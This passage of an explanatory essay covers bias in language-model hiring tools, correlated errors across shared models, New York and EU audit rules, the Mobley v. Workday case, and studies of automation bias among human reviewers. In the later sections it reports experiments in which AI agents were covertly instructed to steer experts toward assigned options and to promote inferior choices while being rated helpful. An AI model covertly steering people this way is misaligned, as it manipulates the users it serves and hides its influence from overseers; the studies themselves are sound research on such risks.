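Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in each pair the same age, so their test could not detect age bias. Bone and colleagues varied age as well as race and sex. They tested ten open models from ten developers, each in its pretrained version and in its finished version, after fine-tuning and any later training. Each prompt described a vacancy and two candidates, and the model chose one to interview. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation year to produce eight combinations of race, sex and age. Across 76 occupations, with ten pairs of candidates for each, eight combinations and 20 repetitions, every model gave 121,600 answers.

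The finished models chose older candidates 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points less often than younger ones. On average, training after pretraining reduced an older candidate's chance of being chosen by 3.6 points. The chance fell in eight of the ten models, most of all in IBM's Granite 4, which went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. For one model, Olmo 3, the researchers could also examine versions from between the training stages. Its age bias grew when developers trained it on examples of good replies. By contrast, Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive biases depended more on pretraining than on instruction data.

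A model might treat an older candidate's having the same listed experience as a younger one as a sign of a slower career, so some of the gap may not be prejudice against age itself. The effect on the applicant is the same, though, and a real employer would usually learn someone's age from a graduation year.

The same training also made the models better at screening applicants. The match between a candidate's qualifications and the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the pretrained models' decisions and 16.5% in the finished models'. Race, sex and age together explained only about 1.6%. A bias this small would be hard to notice in a single decision, but it matters more when the same applicant faces it at every company.

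### Rejected once or rejected everywhere

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable candidate 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

$$0.2^{10}\approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%. If they use five unrelated models, each shared by two employers, it is $0.2^5$, or one in 3,125.

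Candidates receive two wrongful rejections on average in all three cases, so no employer would see a difference in its own error rate. But among 100,000 suitable candidates, the single shared model would leave 20,000 without any interview, while independent employers would probably leave none.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. They proposed that systems with shared components, such as the same training data, are more likely to fail the same people. If so, two employers could buy screening systems from different companies and still reject the same applicants for the same bad reason.

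Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing an algorithm can also harm employers. They called the problem monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In their model, each employer may gain by adopting the most accurate algorithm, but employers as a group can hire worse people than if they had all relied on less accurate, independent judgements.

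A simplified example shows how this can happen. An outstanding applicant applies to two employers. A tool that both can buy recognises her talent 80% of the time, and each employer's own recruiters do so 60% of the time, independently of the tool and of the other employer's recruiters. If both employers make her an offer, she picks one at random. The table gives one employer's chance of hiring her.

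| This employer relies on | Other employer uses the tool | Other employer uses its recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 40% | 56% |
| Its recruiters | 36% | 42% |

Each employer does better with the tool, whatever the other does, so both buy it and each has a 40% chance of hiring her. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have had a 42% chance, because the second employer would sometimes have noticed her when the first did not. But if the recruiters recognised her less than about 55% of the time, both employers would be better off with the shared tool.

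### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how independent different language models are. They first compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

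Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Employers who all switch to more accurate models may therefore reject fewer suitable people in total but overlap more in whom they reject. Some of this agreement would be expected even between unrelated models, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

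The researchers then had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated a quarter of these pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. The errors of two models from different companies typically correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models have in common, because the researchers compared both models with the same human rating. If that rating was too low, both models would appear to have rated the CV too high.

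A simulation used these ratings to choose which applicants employers would interview. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants, and all used the same job description. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants ($0.75^{20}$) would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. With one shared model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. Real employers advertise different jobs, so the overlap in practice should be smaller.

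Bone and colleagues found similar overlap in the models' pairwise choices. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. If each model had been equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, that would happen about 1% of the time. The rate was 5.6% for the pretrained models and 17.3% for the finished ones.

Most of that increase came from closer agreement on which candidate was better qualified, and a candidate who loses to a stronger rival nine times has not necessarily been treated unfairly. But the finished models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones, although both groups had the same qualifications. Human discrimination is less uniform. Kline and colleagues found that it varied widely between companies, so an applicant whom one company treated unfairly had a better chance at another.

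Peng and Garg, who study matching markets, have objected that counting rejections ignores the further offers employers make when jobs stay unfilled. Because of these offers, about as many people end up employed whether or not employers share a model. Applicants whom a shared model rates highly receive several offers and can choose the job they want. Kim and colleagues tested this with 60 applicants and 30 jobs and found that successful applicants got jobs they liked more when all employers used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When employers chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when employers shared a model.

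When employers in that simulation used language models, they did worst if they all shared one, as Kleinberg and Raghavan would have predicted. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected models did, but in this case their accuracy mattered more than variety.

Peng and Garg's argument is a good reply to the claim that shared models destroy jobs, but it is less reassuring for an applicant whom the model undervalues. Even if the total number of jobs stays the same, she loses a second opinion that might have led to a job offer.

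### Repairing one model instead of thousands of managers

A shared model also has an advantage over human recruiters, because its developer can correct it for every employer at once. Mullainathan, who worked on both the bail program and the study of hospital software, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The hospital case supports him, because changing what the software predicted removed most of the disparity faster than anyone could have retrained thousands of doctors.

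The résumé experiments offer some support too. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023, favoured Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. Human employers showed no comparable change between the American experiments of 2004 and 2022, and their preference for White names persisted. Gao and colleagues attribute the change in the models to better training after pretraining, but they did not test this, and the three models differ in many other ways.

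The correction went too far before it settled, so employers who updated their software in 2024 would have replaced one form of discrimination with another. Updates can also introduce an unintended bias, as later training apparently did with age in Granite 4. When thousands of employers share the model, they all get the new bias at once.

The American company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a claim that its application software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Someone had set that rule, so an investigator could find it by reading the software. An investigator has to infer a language model's age bias from thousands of answers, because no such rule is written in the model. The bias in a model that many employers share can therefore be repaired only if someone runs the right test.

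### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares groups defined by sex and by race or ethnicity. Its main measure is the impact ratio:

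$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 192 of 800 women, the selection rates are 30% and 24%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.50 can comply by publishing it, although the figure might help applicants sue under other laws.

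Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men, an employer that interviews only those 20 will interview no women.

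The rules also do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). A tool audited alone could pass and still produce unequal results because recruiters follow its advice for some applicants and ignore it for others, as judges did with risk scores.

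Few employers seem to have complied at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count that found only nineteen audits published in the law's first six months. That count doesn't measure how many employers broke the law, because nobody has a list of those that use such tools.

New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer protection agency had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*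 (2026).

The agency had particular difficulty with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who do not know that a tool screened them cannot complain, so the employers that comply least are the hardest to catch. Fines start at $500 for a first violation (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). The agency has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

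### Europe's data rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes recruitment software as high-risk. It requires human oversight of such software and requires developers to train and test it on data that meet set quality standards. Developers must also check the data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and then prevent or correct those biases.

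These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one category of high-risk systems. National Law Review confirms that this category includes AI used in employment. Systems already on the market before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore keep using an older screening tool without these checks as long as the developer does not significantly change its design.

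A developer cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing each applicant's ethnicity, and European law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The new regulation lets developers use it to detect and correct bias if no other data will do, provided that they protect it, do not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Employers that use the tools may do the same, but they are not required to run the tests.

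### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, job applicants are suing the maker of a shared tool, Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. In a case that began in 2023, an applicant named Mobley accuses the company of discrimination by race, age and disability. The case now also includes claims of sex discrimination.

The US government's position has changed during the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early on. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop enforcing the law on disparate impact, which can make a practice illegal because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. Private applicants can still rely on that law. Workday argues that the law doesn't cover age discrimination against job applicants,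 as HR Dive explains, and two federal appeals courts have agreed in other cases.

In May 2025 the court gave older applicants preliminary permission to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 it ruled that Workday must face the claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Duane Morris notes that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

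In the latest step, on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge in two filings to refuse the proposed nationwide classes and to break up the group of older applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that its customers, not Workday, decide whom to reject. Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is right, Workday's customers may judge applicants differently even though they share a supplier, and the 20% in the example of ten employers would greatly overstate the overlap.

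The company also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A useful comparison would measure how often similar applicants got these outcomes at both kinds of employer. The plaintiffs' evidence is also incomplete because, according to Workday, their expert did not analyse age, which is missing from the data that the company handed over.

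Age is also missing from New York City's audits, although it was the most consistent bias that Bone and colleagues found.

### Biases that affect every group alike

Adding age to the audits would not reveal anchoring. Suppose a tool scores applicants one after another, and each score is pulled towards the previous one. The tool selects 40% of applicants who follow a strong candidate and 20% of equally good applicants who follow a weak one. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in random order, about half of each group will follow a strong candidate and half a weak one, so the tool will select about 30% of each group. The impact ratio will be about 1, even though following a strong candidate doubles an applicant's chance of selection.

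The impact ratio also cancels any error that reduces all groups' chances in the same proportion. If a bias multiplies the selection rates $s_A$ and $s_B$ of two groups by the same factor $c$, then

$$\frac{c\,s_A}{c\,s_B}=\frac{s_A}{s_B}.$$

Omission bias could have this effect, because inviting an applicant requires an action and leaving her application in the pile does not. A tool that prefers inaction might pass over half of the suitable men and half of the suitable women without changing the ratio between their selection rates. The European rules might miss this too, since a bias that harms all groups equally is not obviously discrimination, though a court could still find that it harms fundamental rights.

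Sometimes an irrelevant feature differs between groups. If women mention lower salaries than men and the tool anchors on those figures, an audit may find a low impact ratio for women. But the audit would not show that the salary figures caused this, and a developer who responded by raising all women's scores would leave the anchoring in place.

The name experiments also fail to capture biases that apply regardless of group, partly by design. Bone and colleagues showed each pair of candidates in both orders so that a preference for the first one would cancel out. This makes their measure of group bias more accurate, but that preference can still affect decisions when an employer shows each pair only once. Gao and colleagues asked only whether to invite the applicant, so a general tendency to answer "no" would have lowered both groups' callback rates without necessarily creating a gap between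 them.

To find these biases, an auditor would have to submit the same application twice with one irrelevant change. For anchoring, the change could be the previous applicant's score. For omission bias, one version could ask whether to invite the applicant, and the other could say that everyone gets an interview by default and ask whether to remove her. The auditor should count every decision that changes, not just the net difference between groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the name changed 15% of the decisions, but the net difference was 3 points.

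Even these tests would examine one employer's tool at a time, so they would not show how many applicants are rejected everywhere. Bone and colleagues want central regulators to run standardised audits that measure how much companies' biases overlap. Regulators could send the same test applications to many employers' tools and count the suitable applications that every tool rejects.

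## Human reviewers as a check on AI advice

An audit can examine how a tool treats thousands of applicants, but the usual safeguard for a single decision is a person who sees the tool's recommendation and can reject it. This works only if reviewers notice bad recommendations and reject them, and automation bias makes both less likely.

Researchers can measure this bias more clearly by changing the advice, or its supposed source, while keeping everything else about the case the same. Counting how often reviewers agree with a machine does not measure the bias, because reviewers may agree after checking the work carefully and finding it sound.

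### Advice chosen by a coin flip

People usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In this view, the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another.

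Each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farms. The task was to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or closing it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices involved in the analysis along with the final recommendation. Analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could adjust for differences between farms or compare how farms changed over time. They could assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to larger producers. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case.

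For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

The coin flip separates the agent's influence from the analysts' own preferences. Suppose an agent always recommends yield per hectare and 80% of analysts choose it. The agent may have persuaded them, or most analysts may prefer that measure anyway. With a coin flip, chance alone decides which analysts hear the case for option A and which hear the case for option B. Let $p_A$ be the share who choose A when the agent favours A, and $p_B$ the share who choose A when it favours B. If A is popular for other reasons, both shares rise, so the difference $p_A-p_B$ measures the agent's effect. The share of analysts who follow the agent is

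$$\frac{p_A+(1-p_B)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}.$$

The effect averaged 72 percentage points across the four analytical choices, so participants followed the agent 86% of the time (50 + 72/2). If nobody deliberately went against the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these choices. In the other 28%, participants would have picked the same option regardless of the agent's advice, and the agent favoured that option half the time.

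The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and chance could explain it (p = .069). But the recommendation depends on an estimate, which the analytical choices shape. In an exploratory analysis, the options that the coin had assigned for those four choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would miss most of this influence.

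Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When explaining them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a side. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Nobody suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

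Both options were defensible and the arguments were honest, so following the agent was not a mistake in the ordinary sense. But the coin flip was as irrelevant to the farms as the wheel of fortune was to the number of African countries in the United Nations. The wheel came with no reasons, whereas the analysts heard good reasons for one option and few for the other.

Outside the experiment, an agent's preferences are not random. When the researchers did not instruct the agent to favour anything, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten analysts who use the same agent may therefore reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, and their manager may mistake this for independent agreement. The researchers warn of this false consensus, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

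The 86% figure may be higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers told the agent to take a side. They also used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views about how to measure a farm's productivity. KIberblick adds that nearly a third of participants had at most two years of experience in analysis, and that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started.

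It is uncertain how much expertise protects people. According to IT之家, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, though a sample of 50 could detect only large differences. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science test from a real hiring process. Those who delegated more work finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less of the test as a result.

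Working without the agent may be worse. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. People were not randomly assigned to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the comparison is roughly right, though, the agent prevented many technical errors but also made choices for its users that no error check would flag.

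### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer who is unsure can ask a colleague or send the case back, but only if she recognises her uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit uncertainty.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in written text, so the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. If the AI had been reliable, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might have been delegating sensibly.

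In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The later experiments also varied whether accuracy affected participants' pay. In the second and third, participants could ask for advice, and in the fourth the advice appeared automatically.

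| Experiment | Pay depends on accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. They were also much more confident than participants without AI. In the second experiment, their average confidence without payment was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without AI.

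The payment was 10 cents for a correct answer, minus 10 cents for a wrong one and nothing for declining. If a participant has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

cents on average, so it pays to answer only when $p$ is above one half. Going by the rates in the table, participants in the fourth experiment lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and about 4 cents without it.

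Payment did make people more careful with the advice. In the third experiment, they requested it for an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. In the fourth, payment doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's advice, but that share was still only about half that of people without AI. Payment also led people to answer "I don't know" modestly more often, and this effect was similar with and without AI. The researchers had predicted a smaller effect when AI was available.

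These results do not show what happens when the AI is usually right, which is the situation most reviewers face. Participants had no particular reason to expect it to fail on almost every question, and 10 cents is a small incentive compared with a doctor's or recruiter's responsibility. The experiments also did not record whether people who rejected the advice had looked up the answer elsewhere.

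People may not notice when advice steers them towards a worse everyday choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. They raised the odds that participants preferred such an option by a factor of roughly five to eight, yet at least three quarters of participants called these advisers helpful. Unlike in the farm study, the researchers had designed one option to be best, so following the advice did make people's choices worse.

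### Teachers and a machine's harsh marks

Reviewers can also treat the same error differently depending on who they think made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work that had received 5 out of 10. Half believed a colleague had given the mark, and half believed an algorithm had. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2.

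The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one:

$$\text{gap}=|\text{teacher's mark}-\text{fair mark}|.$$

| Original mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a colleague. The paper's headline figure is a 22% larger gap for the algorithm's marks, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differ by about 14%. For lenient marks, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

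About half of the original error remained whether the mark was attributed to an algorithm or a colleague, although the teachers could have found the fair mark by counting. The original mark evidently acted as an anchor. The remaining error also differed between the two labels, which is an additional bias because a student's answers are worth the same whoever marked them first. This bias came from the teachers, since the mark was identical under both labels.

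The "grading fairness gap" that Goulas and colleagues measure does not compare groups of students. If a marking program were harsher on one group, reviewers who accept a machine's harsh marks more readily would correct less of that social bias, but the experiment did not test this. Another registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), comes closer to testing it by randomly assigning student names to identical work.

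The reason for the teachers' leniency towards a harsh algorithm is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the effect to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability. Yet they report that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both versions, although the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They collected these ratings after the teachers had marked the work, so teachers may have adjusted their opinion of the marker to fit their decision. The effect appeared among teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology, but the evidence that these groups differ from other teachers is weaker.

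### Radiologists who discount good advice

Reviewers do not always defer to AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and information about the patient's background for others. The background information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

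The second mistake is easy to make. Suppose that half of all patients with a certain kind of scan have a disease. A doctor looks at one scan and puts the probability at 80%, and so does the AI. If their evidence were independent, the doctor could multiply the odds:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=16,$$

which gives a probability of 94%. But if both of them reacted to the same shadow on the scan, the AI's opinion adds nothing and the probability is still 80%. A doctor who multiplies the odds has counted the shadow twice.

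Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a doctor or to the AI, and rarely to a doctor with AI assistance. This may produce better diagnoses, but nobody would review the cases the AI handles.

The radiologists differed greatly from the analysts. The radiologists had their own reading of the scan to compare with the prediction, whereas many of the analysts probably had no view when the agent offered one. The form of the advice may matter too, since a probability is easier to ignore than a colleague-like agent that explains its reasons and then does the work. Telling reviewers to trust the machine less could therefore help the analysts but make the radiologists perform worse.

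### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human review. Article 14, which will apply to recruitment software from December 2027, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Software that marks students' work is also high-risk under the Act.

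The article mentions automation bias by name. Developers must provide the system in a way that enables its overseers to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output, particularly when it makes recommendations for people to decide on. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Making reviewers aware that an AI makes mistakes is not enough to make them a reliable check on its advice. In Vicente and Matute's cell experiments, most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, yet warnings did not reliably stop people from copying those mistakes. Awareness is even less likely to help with choices like those in the farm study, where the advice contained no error to notice.

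Article 14 also does not specify how many of a machine's errors a reviewer must catch, or require anyone to measure this. An employer could train its recruiters about automation bias, give them a button that rejects the machine's advice, and never find out whether they use it when they should.

The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera to a database. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little, however, if both people miss the same false matches because they saw the same high-confidence suggestion from the system.

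### Designing a better review

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In the farm study, the agent usually spoke first, so an early commitment would give people a position to defend. But participants who had already taken a side still switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, so this is only a partial safeguard. The study also did not randomly assign who took a side first, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from committing early.

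de Brito Duarte and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2024 review, warn that a first judgement can become an anchor of its own. If the machine agrees, the reviewer may stop thinking critically, and if it disagrees, she may dismiss good advice. The review cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that force people to think, such as delaying the AI's answer, can reduce over-reliance. A first judgement also stops being independent if the reviewer has gradually learned the machine's bias, as people did with the face classifier.

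Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead present the strongest case for each option. Their results make this plausible, because the agent's influence came from honest arguments for one side. A similar remedy reduced framing effects in language models, but the farm study did not test this remedy on reviewers. De Brito Duarte and Campos caution that weighing arguments for and against every option takes effort, which may tempt tired reviewers to accept whichever option the agent seems to favour. An agent with a strong default preference might also produce better arguments for that option, so a developer would need to check that readers who see both cases do not consistently favour it.

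Neither design shows whether reviewers are still deferring to the AI, and asking them is unreliable. Few of the analysts mentioned the agent, and in Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants who repeated more of the AI's mistakes tended to find it more helpful.

An organisation can measure how much its reviewers defer to an agent by repeating the coin flip in its own work. For a sample of decisions with two defensible options, it has the agent argue for one chosen at random, then compares how often reviewers choose option A when the agent argued for A and when it argued for B. If the result resembled the one in the farm study, 100 independent decisions would measure the effect to within about 14 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish heavy deference from none. This method has the best evidence as a measurement because it detected an influence that was largely missing from the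 analysts' own accounts. It does not by itself reduce that influence.

For decisions with a correct answer, the organisation can plant wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers correct. The planted errors should go in both directions, because a school that planted only lenient marks would miss the extra deference to harsh marks that Goulas and colleagues found. The organisation should also plant some correct recommendations that look surprising, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

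Employers can also reward reviewers for catching planted errors. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, paying participants for accuracy made them rely less on wrong advice. The researchers cite earlier work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy. Planted cases have to look like the rest, because reviewers who can guess which cases are tests may be careful only with those. Someone also has to withdraw each planted error before it reaches a real student, patient or job applicant.
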